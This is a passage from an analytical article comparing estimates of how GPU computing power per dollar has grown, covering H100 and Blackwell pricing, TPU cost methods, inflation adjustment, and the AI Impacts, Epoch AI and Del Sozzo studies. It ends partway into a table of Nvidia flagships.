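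For Blackwell, most buyers have moved from eight-GPU servers to a rack of 72 GPUs called the GB200 NVL72. SemiAnalysis estimates that a rack costs $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, while Huang expected a standalone B200 to cost $30,000 to $40,000. The rack price includes a lot of networking equipment that older eight-GPU servers didn't have, so the per-GPU prices of the two systems are not quite comparable.

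### The H100 at each price

The table below divides the H100's dense FP16 speed of 989.4 TFLOPS by each price. Nvidia's DGX H100 seems to have no public list price, so the server rows use SemiAnalysis's estimates for servers built around the HGX, Nvidia's eight-GPU H100 board.

| Price | Dollars per GPU | Billion FP16 operations per second per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Top of analysts' range, March 2024 | 40,000 | 24.7 |
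| One eighth of a server, 2023 | 33,750 | 29.3 |
| Epoch AI's module price, 2023 | 30,000 | 33.0 |
| Epoch AI's module price, 2025 | 26,000 | 38.1 |
| One eighth of a server, largest cloud companies, 2025 | 23,750 | 41.7 |
| Reported selling price, September 2024 | 20,000 to 23,000 | 43.0 to 49.5 |

At 30% growth a year, the gap between the first and last rows equals about 2.6 years of progress. The whole server in 2025 is cheaper than Epoch AI's module price for the same year. The server estimate is for the very largest buyers, while Epoch AI's price is an average that includes the more expensive H200.

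FLOP/s per dollar can rise without any new chip. The price of an H100 module fell 13% between 2023 and 2025, so a dollar bought 15% more FLOP/s. A study that uses only launch prices leaves out this gain.

### Chips without a sale price

Google has only recently begun selling its TPUs to other companies, so in 2023 Epoch AI estimated their prices from cloud rental rates. To do this, it had to assume a profit margin of 40%. The method also requires a guess about how long the chip will be rented out. A chip that rents for $1 an hour brings in about $17,500 over two years of constant use. Subtracting a 40% margin gives an estimated price of $10,500. A 60% margin would give $7,000, making FLOP/s per dollar 50% higher.

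In later work on chip sales, Epoch AI estimates what Google pays for its TPUs. It adds up the cost of the processor, the memory, the packaging that joins them, and the board and assembly, then adds the profit of Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips. At a gross margin of 60%, a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 sells for $2,500, because the cost is the remaining 40% of the price. For the TPU v7, from 2025, the estimate is $9,800 to $14,700, with a median of $12,000. Outside estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000.

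Neither method gives a market price. Epoch AI acknowledges that using procurement cost favors TPUs, since an outside buyer would probably pay more, whereas the price of an Nvidia GPU already includes Nvidia's margin. Pilz and colleagues instead priced TPUs by comparing their performance and manufacturing cost with those of similar Nvidia chips. This brings TPU prices closer to Nvidia's, but it also assumes away much of the difference a buyer would want to measure.

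### Adjusting for inflation

Studies spanning many years usually convert prices to real dollars, but they don't all use the same index. Our World in Data uses the US consumer price index, which tracks what households buy, because it shows what else the money could have bought. Its researchers would have preferred an index for AI goods and services, but no comprehensive one exists. Epoch AI, for its 30% estimate, and Pilz and colleagues use an index of what companies charge for data processing and hosting.

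Adjusting prices with any index that rises makes growth in FLOP/s per dollar look faster, because it makes the older chips more expensive in today's money. Suppose FLOP/s per nominal dollar grows 30% a year, a doubling time of 2.6 years. If consumer prices rise 3% a year, the real growth rate is 33.9% and the doubling time is 2.4 years. With an industry index that rises only 1% a year, growth is 31.3% and the doubling time is 2.5 years. An index of computer prices would be a poor choice, since it falls as chips improve and would cancel out the progress the study is meant to measure.

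Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has improved 49% a year since 2023 in real dollars, or 45% in nominal dollars. The H100's specifications did not change between 2023 and 2025, but its real performance per dollar rose 25%, from 0.80 to 1.00 on Epoch AI's scale. The lower price raised it by about 15% and inflation by about 8%, which multiply to roughly 25%.

Inflation matters more in a long series. Our World in Data's FP32 series starts in 2008, is in 2024 dollars, and takes its release prices from Epoch AI's hardware database. *A Dollar Buys Far More AI Computation Than a Decade Ago* (Ponce, 2026) redrew the series in May 2026. The best value rose from roughly 500 million FLOP/s per dollar for Nvidia's GeForce GTX 280 in June 2008 to over 50 billion for AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX in December 2022, a gain of about 100x. US consumer prices rose about 36% over that period, so the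 gain in nominal dollars is closer to 74x. The doubling time is 2.2 years in real dollars and 2.3 in nominal dollars. Adjusting for inflation therefore raises the total gain by about a third but barely changes the growth rate.

Both of these cards are for gaming, and the series is not a good guide to what AI companies have bought since 2023. The newest of the 51 GPUs in Our World in Data's *Computational performance per dollar* (2025) is AMD's MI300X, from December 2023. The series does not include Blackwell, but adding it would not raise the top of the chart. A Blackwell GPU delivers 80 TFLOPS in FP32 and costs $35,000 to $40,000, which works out to 2.0 to 2.3 billion operations per second per dollar. That is about the same as the H100 and less than a twentieth of the AMD gaming card's figure. Our World in Data scheduled its next update for October 2026.

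### What the purchase price leaves out

Pilz and colleagues multiply the price of the chips in an AI cluster by 1.64 to get the price of the servers, then by 1.23 to add the network between servers. The cluster's hardware therefore costs 2.02 times as much as its chips. The chips account for about half of the hardware cost, and the network between servers accounts for 19%.

The largest cluster in their dataset, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 H100s and H200s in March 2025, with an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion and a peak speed of 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in FP16. That is $35,000 per chip and 28.6 billion FLOP/s per dollar, about three quarters of the figure for a bare H100 at its 2025 price. Working backwards through the same multipliers and the 15% discount gives a chip price of around $20,000, at the bottom of the range in the table. However, Pilz and colleagues think the true cost of a system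 could be about three times higher or lower than their estimate.

Buildings and power equipment add to the cost. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is computing hardware. If chips make up half of the hardware cost, they account for about a third of the cost of the whole site.

Electricity is a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI estimated that a one-gigawatt data center with Blackwell racks costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run. It assumed that the servers average 71% of full power, that cooling and other overhead add 14%, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The power bill is then about $0.6 billion a year, or 7% of the total.

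Leaving out electricity probably has little effect on the growth rate either. According to Epoch AI's overview of AI chips, operations per watt and operations per dollar have improved at about the same pace, so the power drawn per dollar of chips has stayed roughly flat. The annual cost depends much more on how long the equipment lasts. In the same data-center model, the annual cost rises from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years, and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

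## Estimates for GPUs of every kind, 2006 to 2021

Between 2017 and 2022, three small research groups estimated how fast FLOP/s per dollar was growing, using as many GPUs as they could find speeds and prices for. They included gaming, workstation and server GPUs and mostly used FP32 speeds. Their estimated doubling times ranged from 1.5 to about 5 years. Much of that spread depends on whether they tracked the best-value GPU on sale at each date or fitted a trend to every model, and on how they handled the earliest chips.

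### Following the best-value card

For about 25 years, computing power per dollar had grown tenfold roughly every four years, and forecasters used that trend to predict when the hardware for a human-level AI would become affordable. In 2017, AI Impacts checked whether the trend still held, using speeds and launch prices from Wikipedia for Nvidia and AMD GPUs and for Xeon Phi, a line of Intel processors. The highest FP32 FLOP per dollar had risen either about threefold in eight years or tenfold in ten, depending on how AI Impacts read its chart. At those rates, it would grow tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or double every 3.0 to 4.8 years, much slower than the old trend.

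They checked this against Passmark, a website that runs its own speed test on GPUs and lists the ones with the best value. Archived copies of the list gave card prices at each date. Some cards with extremely good values appeared and then vanished, which would be odd if hardware had really become that cheap. The researchers therefore tracked the 95th percentile of the top 50 cards, which doubled every 3.7 years.

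Asya Bergal's 2020 study for AI Impacts used far more data. For launch prices, Bergal fitted an exponential curve to the lowest price per FLOP/s in each ten-day period. From late 2007 to January 2020, the price per FP32 FLOP/s fell about 17% a year, or tenfold in 12.5 years. The lowest price, $0.03 per billion FLOP/s, dated from 2017. AI Impacts offered a Facebook group of about 750 people $20 for finding a GPU with a lower price per FLOP/s, and after two months nobody had claimed the money.

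Launch prices don't reflect later discounts on older cards, so Bergal also collected 38,138 resale prices for 352 GPUs, covering 2011 to early 2020. The prices came from Passmark, which seems to have taken them from Amazon, Newegg and eBay. Bergal matched each price to the card's peak speed and converted it to 2019 dollars. Some prices were brief offers on one or a few cards, so in each ten-day window Bergal threw out the cheapest 5% of the data and kept the lowest price that remained. For FP16, which had fewer prices, the windows were 30 days long.

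The results, in years for a tenfold fall in price, were:

| Format | Launch prices | Resale prices | Resale prices before 2017 | AI Impacts' overall estimate | Equivalent doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 12.5 | 17 | 16 | 17 | 5.1 |
| FP16 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 3.0 |
| FP16 fused multiply-add | 4 | 4.5 | not given | 5 | 1.5 |

AI Impacts based its overall estimates on resale prices, which it thought were closer to what people paid. In FP32, resale prices give noticeably slower progress than launch prices, partly because the resale data begin in 2011 and the launch data in 2007. Starting both in 2011 narrows the gap, to 17 years for resale prices and 13.5 for launch prices.

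The rest of the gap comes from shrinking discounts. In March 2011 the best-value card was AMD's Radeon HD 5850, which had launched at $259 and was selling for $185. The best resale price per FLOP/s was then about a quarter below the best launch price. At the fitted rates of decline, the difference would have disappeared by 2020. Buyers of older cards therefore saw FLOP/s per dollar grow more slowly than launch prices suggest.

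GPU prices rose in 2017, when cryptocurrency miners were buying cards, but the mining boom can't explain the slow FP32 rate. Bergal refitted the trend using only prices up to the end of 2016 and got 16 years instead of 17. The same check on FP16 is much weaker, because it covers only two years of prices and AI Impacts reports the result inconsistently, as both a fall of 14% a year and a tenfold fall in 8 years. At 14% a year, a tenfold fall would take about 15 years, so one of those numbers must be wrong.

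The choice of price data had a larger effect than the mining boom. Bergal also had 319,147 prices for 284 GPUs from price comparison sites. Some were plainly false, such as low 2014 prices for the FirePro S7150, which AMD released two years later. AI Impacts used this dataset only as a check. On its own, it implied that FP32 FLOP per dollar rose tenfold every 12 years, compared with every 16 years when combined with the Passmark data. The 95% interval for the Passmark result, 16.3 to 18.1 years, does not include uncertainty from the choice of price data.

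Data on later chips support the slow rate of improvement in FP32 performance per dollar. The 2017 record of $0.03 per billion FLOP/s is about 33 billion FLOP/s per dollar, or 27 billion in 2024 dollars. In Our World in Data's series, the best value at the end of 2022 was a little over 50 billion, for AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, so the best FP32 performance per dollar had roughly doubled in a little over five years.

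### Why FP16 got cheaper faster

AI Impacts tracked FP16 in two series, one for ordinary operations and one for fused multiply-adds, because tensor cores can do only fused multiply-adds. The fused multiply-add series includes every GPU in the ordinary series, plus the tensor-core speeds of newer cards, so any difference between the two comes from tensor cores.

Over the five years of resale data, the FP16 price fell by a factor of about 3 and the fused multiply-add price by a factor of about 13. Most of the gap came from a one-time gain from tensor cores. Bergal estimated that some cards with them offered about three times the value of earlier cards. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu of Epoch AI later objected that Bergal's fused multiply-add trend rested on only nine data points.

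Bergal also doubted that the FP16 trend reflected a lasting rate of progress. Three people, one of them an Nvidia employee, told AI Impacts that FP32 and FP16 units compete for space on a chip. When buyers wanted more FP16 for deep learning, designers could give it a larger share of the chip, and FP16 would get cheaper quickly even if the underlying technology was improving no faster than before. Bergal called this a possible "catching up" effect. If so, the rate should fall back once designers stop shifting space to FP16, and extending the five-year trend would overstate future gains.

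### Fitting every model

The fastest of the three estimates came from the Median Group, a small research organization, which in 2018 put the FP32 doubling time at 1.5 years. It used data on 223 Nvidia and AMD GPUs and gave more weight to those with more FLOP/s per dollar, because the unweighted points did not look like a straight line on a log scale. The Median Group has since corrected its estimate, after Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found problems in it.

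Hobbhahn and Besiroglu reused the Median Group's data in a study that Epoch AI published in 2022. They merged it with data on 413 Nvidia, AMD and Intel GPUs from the dataset behind *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019), which analyzed the public specifications of released chips. Removing duplicates and near-identical versions of the same product left 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021.

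The Median Group's data included speeds for some GPUs from before 2006. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu dropped these GPUs because they didn't know where the speeds came from and doubted that GPUs built only for graphics were comparable with later ones. The old points also looked out of place on the graph.

These are their results for FLOP/s per dollar:

| GPUs | Number | Doubling time (years) | 95% interval (years) | Growth per year |
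|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, FP32 | 470 | 2.46 | 2.24 to 2.72 | 33% |
| Used in machine learning, FP32 | 26 | 2.07 | 1.54 to 3.13 | 40% |
| Best value in each month, FP32 | 57 | 2.95 | 2.54 to 3.52 | 26% |
| All with a known FP16 speed | 91 | 2.30 | 1.69 to 3.62 | 35% |

Speed doubled every 2.31 years across the 470 GPUs, only slightly faster than speed per dollar. The price of a typical model therefore rose by about 2% a year, compared with about 15% a year for the launch prices of Nvidia's data-center GPUs.

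Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also checked whether GPUs with known prices were unusual. They fitted the speed trend again for all 1,848 GPUs with a known speed, with or without a price, and got almost the same line. GPUs with known prices tended to be faster than the others but improved at about the same rate.

### Why the best cards improved more slowly

It may seem strange that the best-value cards took 2.95 years to double while GPUs in general took 2.46. The same market can produce both numbers, and the faster one for machine learning too. Suppose four cards are on sale in 2010 and four in 2020, with these values of FLOP/s per dollar in arbitrary units:

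| | 2010 | 2020 | Gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four cards | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 32, 32, 64, 64 | 16x (geometric mean) | 2.5 years |
| Best value | 8 | 64 | 8x | 3.3 years |
| Card a research lab buys | 2 | 64 | 32x | 2.0 years |

A log-linear fit through all eight cards passes through the geometric mean of each year, about 2.8 in 2010 and 45 in 2020. The mean rose about 16x while the best card's FLOP per dollar rose only 8x, because the worst cards caught up with the best.

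The lab in the last row gained the most because it started with a poor-value GPU and ended with the best-value one. Something like this may have happened in machine learning. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu took their 26 GPUs from a collection of 75 papers on milestone AI models. The older GPUs offered middling value for their time, while the newest were among the best. The 2.07-year doubling time may therefore partly reflect changes in which GPUs labs chose to buy, and a lab that already buys the best-value card can't repeat that gain.

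A line through the best values also depends on whether the researchers found the best cards. Missing one card has little effect on a line through hundreds of models, but it can move a best-value line a lot, especially at the start. Our World in Data's series starts with the GeForce GTX 280. The Radeon HD 5850 came out fifteen months later and offered about ten times as many FLOP/s per dollar. Progress was probably slower than that, and the series probably lacks better-value cards from 2008. If so, its doubling time of 2.2 years is too short.

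### Why Hobbhahn and Besiroglu settled on 2.5 years

"Trends in GPU Price-Performance" gives about 2.5 years as the best estimate of the doubling time from 2006 to 2021, with anything below 2 years or above 3 implausible given the data. This estimate is based on all GPUs, the group with the most data. The paper sets aside the faster figure for machine learning GPUs because buying habits could have affected it and because it was not significantly different from the overall one. The 2.5-year estimate matches what Ajeya Cotra assumed in 2020 for the years around 2025, although Cotra thought the doubling time from 2008 to 2018 had been 3 to 4 years.

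The argument for ignoring FP16 was weaker. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found no significant difference between the FP16 and FP32 trends, so they used FP32, which had five times as many GPUs. But the interval for FP16's doubling time ran from 1.69 to 3.62 years, or growth of 51% to 21% a year. With an interval that wide, the test would probably have missed it if FP16 had been improving much faster than FP32.

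### Scatter and the first two years

One reader of the study pointed out that the GPUs scatter over more than a factor of ten and questioned giving the doubling time to three significant figures, as 2.46 years. The third figure is indeed meaningless, since the interval runs from 2.24 to 2.72. The interval is still fairly narrow despite the wide scatter because the deviations of 470 GPUs mostly cancel out. Assuming that release dates fall evenly over the 15 years, the interval implies that a typical GPU lies a factor of about 3.5 above or below the trend line.

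More seriously, the same reader said that the points before 2008 seemed to follow a different pattern from the rest, and judged by eye that the doubling time after 2008 was more than four years. An interval doesn't account for this, because it assumes that one straight line describes the whole period.

GPUs released near the start or end of the period affect the slope of the fitted line most, so a few unusual years at the start can change it a lot. Suppose FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 3.0 years and release dates were spread evenly, but GPUs from the first two years offered a third of the FLOP/s per dollar that this trend implies. A line fitted to all the GPUs would then give a doubling time of about 2.5 years. This is only an illustration, since Hobbhahn and Besiroglu did not publish a separate fit for the later years.

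Other evidence supports the reader's point. Bergal left out the first launch price in the AI Impacts data, from 2007, suspecting that cheaper hardware had existed at the time. Without it, the best launch prices gave a doubling time of 3.8 years, compared with 2.95 for the best-value GPUs in Epoch AI's data, which start in 2006. The datasets and end dates differ too, so the early chips may explain only part of that gap. In a discussion of the Median Group's data, another commenter plausibly suggested that the unusually rapid gains from 2007 to 2012 came from Nvidia and AMD redesigning graphics chips for general computing, which they could do only once.

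### FP32 was the wrong measure for AI

Hobbhahn later judged that the study was still technically accurate but had probably misled people. FP32 was the wrong measure for modern machine learning because it ignored tensor cores and shorter number formats, and Hobbhahn said the authors had known this at the time. The slow FP32 trend had persuaded Hobbhahn that hardware was improving less than people thought and that most AI progress came from spending more on larger training runs. Hobbhahn still thinks spending mattered most, but now believes effective computing power has probably grown faster than Moore's law, which the 2022 study took as a doubling every two years.

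Hobbhahn and two colleagues tried to fix this in Epoch AI's 2023 study. The 2022 result is still a reasonable estimate of how FP32 FLOP per dollar changed for a typical GPU model over those 15 years, though the early chips may make it somewhat too fast. It's a poor guide to what an AI lab could buy in 2021, when tensor cores did most of the computation.

### An economists' estimate

In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) put the fall in the price of a given FP32 speed at 24% a year over 17 years. They used this figure when they asked whether generative AI is likely to keep raising productivity for decades, as electric power did. Falling computing costs matter to that question because a technology raises productivity only if people can do more with the same spending.

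The calculation compares two Nvidia gaming cards:

| | GeForce 8800 GT (2007) | GeForce RTX 4060 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $349 | $299 |
| FP32 speed | 0.3 TFLOPS | 15.1 TFLOPS |
| Price per TFLOPS | $1,163 | $20 |

The price per TFLOPS of these two cards fell by a factor of about 58 over 17 years. The natural logarithm of 58 divided by 17 is 0.24, so the 24% is a continuous rate, the β of a log-linear fit. The price actually fell by about 21% a year, which halved it every 2.9 years. A fall of 24% a year would have halved it every 2.5 years.

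These prices are in nominal dollars, and US consumer prices rose about 50% over the period. In real dollars, the gain is closer to 88x and the doubling time is 2.6 years. That is near the 2.46 years for Epoch AI's 470 GPUs, although two cards are weak evidence by themselves. Baily and co-authors call the pair representative of a broader trend and support this with a chart of many Nvidia and AMD GPUs that includes a fitted line for each company.

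The comparison leaves out tensor cores, which the RTX 4060 has and the 8800 GT doesn't. The tensor cores of the RTX 4090, a GPU from the same generation as the RTX 4060, are four times as fast in FP16 as its general-purpose cores are in FP32. If that ratio also holds for the RTX 4060, the gain rises from 58x to about 235x, and the doubling time falls from 2.9 to 2.2 years in nominal dollars. Baily and colleagues say that TFLOPS probably understate progress in AI hardware, partly because of tensor cores.

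The chart uses data from TechPowerUp, an online database of GPU specifications that mostly lists the speeds of general-purpose cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the database mixes laptop, desktop, workstation and data-center GPUs, so chips that AI developers seldom use count as much as the ones that fill their data centers.

*The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, repeats the comparison and the 24%. They also write that the prices of leading GPUs have "increased dramatically", though by less than performance. That is true of data-center GPUs, but in their example the newer card costs $50 less than the older one.

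## The trend across Nvidia's data-center GPUs, 2007 to 2025

Most AI work runs on Nvidia's data-center GPUs. The studies from 2017 to 2022 mixed these with gaming and workstation cards, but Del Sozzo and colleagues studied them alone. They found that from 2007 to 2025, FP16 speed per dollar grew 40.8% a year, doubling every 2.0 years, and FP32 speed per dollar grew 31.3% a year, doubling every 2.5 years.

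### The data

The dataset covers 102 GPUs, from the C870 to the B300. The researchers took the list of models from two online databases, TechPowerUp and VideoCardz, and left out Nvidia's "superchips", which combine a GPU with a CPU. Most of the speeds came from Nvidia's documents. Nvidia publishes less about its newest chips than it did about earlier ones, so the researchers worked out the speeds of the B200 and B300 from the specifications of eight-GPU boards. They took launch prices from the same databases and other collections, including Epoch AI's, but found a usable price for only 68 of the GPUs.

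The trend for each number format uses each GPU's highest dense speed in that format, whichever type of core delivers it. For FP16, that means tensor cores from the V100 onwards. Chips older than the P100 had no FP16 hardware, so the FP16 series uses their FP32 speeds. The FP32 series switches to tensor cores in 2020, when the A100 introduced TF32. Both series therefore include a one-time jump from the switch to tensor cores.

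| Format | Dense growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Growth with sparsity | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 40.8% | 2.0 | 49.7% | 1.7 |
| FP32 | 31.3% | 2.5 | 39.6% | 2.1 |
| FP64, chips with few FP64 units | 4.9% | 14.4 | not applicable | not applicable |

The dense and sparse series are identical until 2020. After that, every sparse figure is twice the dense one, which adds 8 or 9 percentage points to the fitted rate. Few workloads get that doubling, so the dense rates are the better guide.

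Release date explains 90% of the variation in the logarithm of FP16 speed per dollar among the 68 GPUs. This implies a 90% interval of roughly 38% to 44% for the annual improvement, so scatter among the chips can't explain a rate as low as 30%.

For FP64, the researchers separated chips with more than eight FP64 units per cluster of cores from chips with eight or fewer. The 4.9% is for the second group, which is mostly chips that Nvidia also designed for graphics. FP64 speed on Nvidia's flagships peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since, and the B300 has so few FP64 units that it belongs in the second group. Laboratories that run their simulations in FP64 have gained much less from recent chips than AI companies have.

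Memory has lagged too. Capacity per dollar grew 9% to 11% a year and bandwidth per dollar 5% to 8%, depending on the type of memory. Over ten years, those rates would multiply FP16 speed per dollar by about 30 but bandwidth per dollar by at most about 2. A program that spends most of its time waiting for memory would therefore gain far less than 30-fold.

### Speed growth and price growth

The fitted 40.8% annual growth in FLOP per dollar combines 62.3% growth in FP16 speed with 14.8% growth in launch prices (1.623/1.148 is about 1.41). On a natural log scale, speed rose 0.484 a year and price rose 0.138, so higher prices offset 28% of the gain in speed.

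Leaving out the 34 GPUs without prices barely changed the speed trend. In log-linear fits to any one set of chips, the slope for FLOP per dollar is exactly the slope for speed minus the slope for price. The speed of the 68 priced GPUs must therefore have grown 61.6% a year (1.408 × 1.148 − 1), compared with 62.3% for all 102. It is unknown whether the prices of the other 34 rose at the same rate as those of the priced GPUs.

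Release date explains 91% of the variation in FP16 speed but only 54% of the variation in price, probably because Nvidia sells small, cheap data-center cards alongside its flagships.

Power use grew only 4.6% a year, so FP16 speed per watt grew about 55% a year, noticeably faster than speed per dollar. But Epoch AI found that the two had improved at about the same pace. If Del Sozzo and colleagues are right, electricity is a shrinking part of the cost of a calculation, and including it would show slightly faster progress than counting the purchase price alone. However, power use in their data grew slowly partly because a standard plug-in card can draw only about 300 watts. Of the 102 GPUs, 60 are rated between 200 and 300 watts.

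### Why the fastest chips improve more slowly per dollar

The researchers also fitted trends to 18 flagships. For each year, they took the GPUs with a known launch price and picked the one with the highest average of FP16, FP32 and FP64 speeds.

| Growth per year | All data-center GPUs | Fastest GPU of each year |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 62.3% | 68.7% |
| Launch price | 14.8% | 22.7% |
| FP16 speed per dollar | 40.8% | 37.5% |
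| FP32 speed per dollar | 31.3% | 28.6% |

The flagships' growth rates in FLOP per dollar are calculated by dividing the growth in speed by the growth in price. They are consistent with the paper's statement that flagships trail the full dataset by two to three percentage points.

Flagships' speed grew faster than that of the rest of the line, but their prices outpaced the rest by even more. The paper's figures imply launch prices of about $1,500 for the C870 and $55,000 for the B300, a 37-fold increase in 18 years. On a log scale, higher prices offset 39% of the flagships' gain in speed. Buyers may accept the higher prices because fewer, faster chips need less networking, which isn't included in the price of a chip.

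The last two flagships, the B200 and B300, have the same dense FP16 speed in the dataset, 2,250 TFLOPS, but the implied price rose from $45,000 to $55,000, so FP16 speed per dollar fell 18%. The B300's main gain is in FP4, which the study doesn't track. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that the FP16 trend can stand in for shorter formats, but they name the B300 as an exception because of its unusually high FP4 speed. If later chips also gain mainly in FP4, the FP16 trend will understate the improvement for buyers who use FP4.

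### The disagreement with Epoch AI

Del Sozzo and colleagues compare their rates for dense arithmetic with Epoch AI's:

| Growth per year | Speed, Del Sozzo and colleagues | Speed, Epoch AI | Speed per dollar, Del Sozzo and colleagues | Speed per dollar, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 62% | 36% | 41% | 30% |
| FP32 | 51% | 28% | 31% | 30% |

Epoch AI's 36% figure for speed comes from *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024). Its 30% figure for speed per dollar is a single estimate, applied here to both formats. In FP32, the two groups are far apart on speed but almost agree on speed per dollar, so their disagreement about speed per dollar is only about FP16.

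Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons for the differences. Epoch AI's data cover about 170 devices from many makers, while theirs cover one product line. Epoch AI also tracks general-purpose cores and tensor cores as separate series, while Del Sozzo and colleagues pool them, arguing that the two compete for space on the chip. Nvidia can remove FP64 units to make room for tensor cores, as it did on the B300, and a series for only one kind of core would show either the loss or the gain, but not both.

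The chip list that Epoch AI published with the 36% makes it possible to test both reasons. These are log-linear fits to FP16 speeds from that list:

| Chips | Cores counted | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| P100, V100, A100, H100 | General-purpose only | 33% |
| P100, V100, A100, H100 | Tensor cores from the V100 on | 71% |
| 59 chips from all makers | Tensor cores and their equivalents | 33% |
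| The 34 Nvidia data-center chips among them | Tensor cores | 35% |

Pooling general-purpose and tensor cores changes the rate far more than limiting the data to Nvidia's data-center chips, which adds only about 2 percentage points. On the same four chips, counting only general-purpose cores gives a rate close to Epoch AI's, while switching to tensor cores when they appear gives 71%. That is higher than Del Sozzo and colleagues' 62% because the four chips span only six years, so the jump to tensor cores has a larger effect on the rate.

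Epoch AI also doesn't fully separate general-purpose cores from tensor cores. Its FP16 series for general-purpose cores correctly lists the H100 at 130 TFLOPS, but the 2,200 TFLOPS it lists for the B200 is a tensor-core speed. The 36% would probably be lower without entries like that at the end of the series.

Pooling is the better choice for describing what buyers have gained since 2007, because an AI developer who bought a V100 did use its tensor cores. It is a poor basis for a forecast, because chips can move from general-purpose cores to tensor cores only once.

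### What explains the gap per dollar

The paper's two reasons are much weaker for speed per dollar. Epoch AI calculated its 30% figure from leading data-center hardware only, not from 170 mixed devices, so its selection is similar to the flagships that Del Sozzo and colleagues used.

Separating general-purpose cores from tensor cores doesn't explain it either, because the rate for general-purpose cores alone is far below 30%. At the implied prices, the C870 delivered 0.23 billion FP32 operations per second per dollar in 2007. The B200's general-purpose cores deliver 1.4 to 1.8 billion, depending on whether one uses Epoch AI's FP32 speed or the higher one in Nvidia's Blackwell specifications. That is six to eight times as many in 17 years, or growth of 11% to 13% a year. In FP16 on tensor cores, the B200 delivers 50 billion, about 217 times the C870's figure, or growth of 37% a year. That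 gain equals 7.8 doublings, about five of which came from the move to tensor cores and shorter numbers.

Adjusting for inflation widens the gap. Del Sozzo and colleagues used nominal prices to make their results easier to compare with published studies of computer and chip prices, while Epoch AI's 30% is in real dollars. US consumer prices rose about 50% from 2007 to 2024, or 2.4% a year, so the 40.8% becomes about 44% in real dollars, compared with Epoch AI's 30%.

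Epoch AI's use of server prices probably doesn't explain the gap either. Server prices seem to have risen less than GPU prices up to the H100, which would make Epoch AI's growth rate higher, not lower.

The choice of years could explain most of it. From the V100 in June 2017 to the B200 in March 2024, FP16 speed on tensor cores rose from 125 to 2,250 TFLOPS, or 18-fold, which is 53% a year. If flagship prices rose 22.7% a year over that stretch, as they did on average over the whole period, speed per dollar grew 25% a year in nominal dollars and 28% in real ones. Changing one thing at a time, the steps from one estimate to the other are:

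| Estimate of growth in FP16 speed per dollar | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 68 GPUs, 2007 to 2025, nominal dollars | 41% |
| The same in real dollars | 44% |
| Fastest GPU of each year only, real dollars | 41% |
| V100 to B200 only, real dollars | 28% |
| Epoch AI's estimate, real dollars | 30% |

Starting the series after tensor cores arrived gives a figure close to Epoch AI's, while including their arrival gives one close to Del Sozzo and colleagues'. The match could be partly luck, because the calculation uses an 18-year average for price growth, and Epoch AI has described its trend as going back to the early 2010s, well before tensor cores. Epoch AI's rate is also based on only a handful of chips, so it is sensitive to the date and price used for each one.

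If this explanation is right, 41% a year is a fair summary of the whole period since 2007, but FP16 speed per dollar on flagships has grown closer to 25% to 30% a year since 2017.

### Partly notional prices

Del Sozzo and colleagues say the price data were the hardest part of the work. Nvidia rarely announces prices for its top data-center chips, so they call such a chip's launch price "more of a theoretical economic notion" than a published number.

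Some of the prices in the dataset look high. The implied price of the B200 is $45,000, but Jensen Huang expected it to cost $30,000 to $40,000. The paper's comparison of chips Nvidia can export implies a price of about $40,000 for the H200, while Huang's sales figures for 2025 work out to an average of $25,000 per Hopper GPU.

Changing a single price has little effect on the flagships' growth in FP16 speed per dollar. If the B200's price were $35,000, for example, the rate would rise by only about half a percentage point. The effect would be larger if many prices were wrong in the same direction. If the dataset's flagship prices for 2022 to 2025 were all 50% too high and the earlier ones were right, correcting them would raise the rate by about 3 points, from 37.5% to around 40%. The real correction is probably smaller, because large buyers also got discounts on older chips.

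The researchers also acknowledge that they didn't examine how Nvidia divided up the area of each chip, so they can't say how much of the trend came from larger chips and how much from better designs. They didn't use benchmarks, because no single benchmark covers GPUs from 2007 to 2025. They doubt that the rates will last, since two of the main sources of the gains, shorter number formats and joining several pieces of silicon into one GPU, may soon give diminishing returns.

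## What each Nvidia generation added, from Tesla to Blackwell

FP16 speed per dollar improved unevenly across Nvidia's flagships. It nearly quadrupled in about a year from the P100 to the V100, then rose only about 1.7x over the next three years. A growth rate fitted to many chips, such as the 41% a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for this measure, smooths out these differences.

### Eleven flagships at launch prices

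The table below uses the price of one card or module around launch, in nominal dollars. For the early chips, Nvidia or the press published these prices at the time. eWeek's *Nvidia Tackles High-Performance Computing* (2007) gave $1,499 for the C870, NVIDIA (2009) announced $2,499 for the C2050, and AnandTech's *NVIDIA Launches Tesla K80, GK210 GPU* listed $5,499 for the K40 and $5,000 for the K80. Epoch AI gives release prices of $5,700 for the P100 and, in the guide to its hardware database, $15,000 for the A100.

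The other prices are estimates. Epoch AI puts the H100 at about $30,000 in 2022, the GB200 at $33,000 to $42,000 and the GB300 at $38,000 to $49,000. The table uses the midpoint of each range. The $10,000 price for the V100 is rough.

The last two rows are for the GB200 and GB300, the versions of the B200 and B300 in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. These run about 10% faster than the standalone chips. For chips older than the P100, the FP16 column repeats the FP32 speed. The last two columns are in billions of operations per second per dollar.

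| Chip | Year | Price | FP32 (TFLOPS) | Best dense FP16 (TFLOPS) | TPP | FP32 per dollar | FP16 per dollar |
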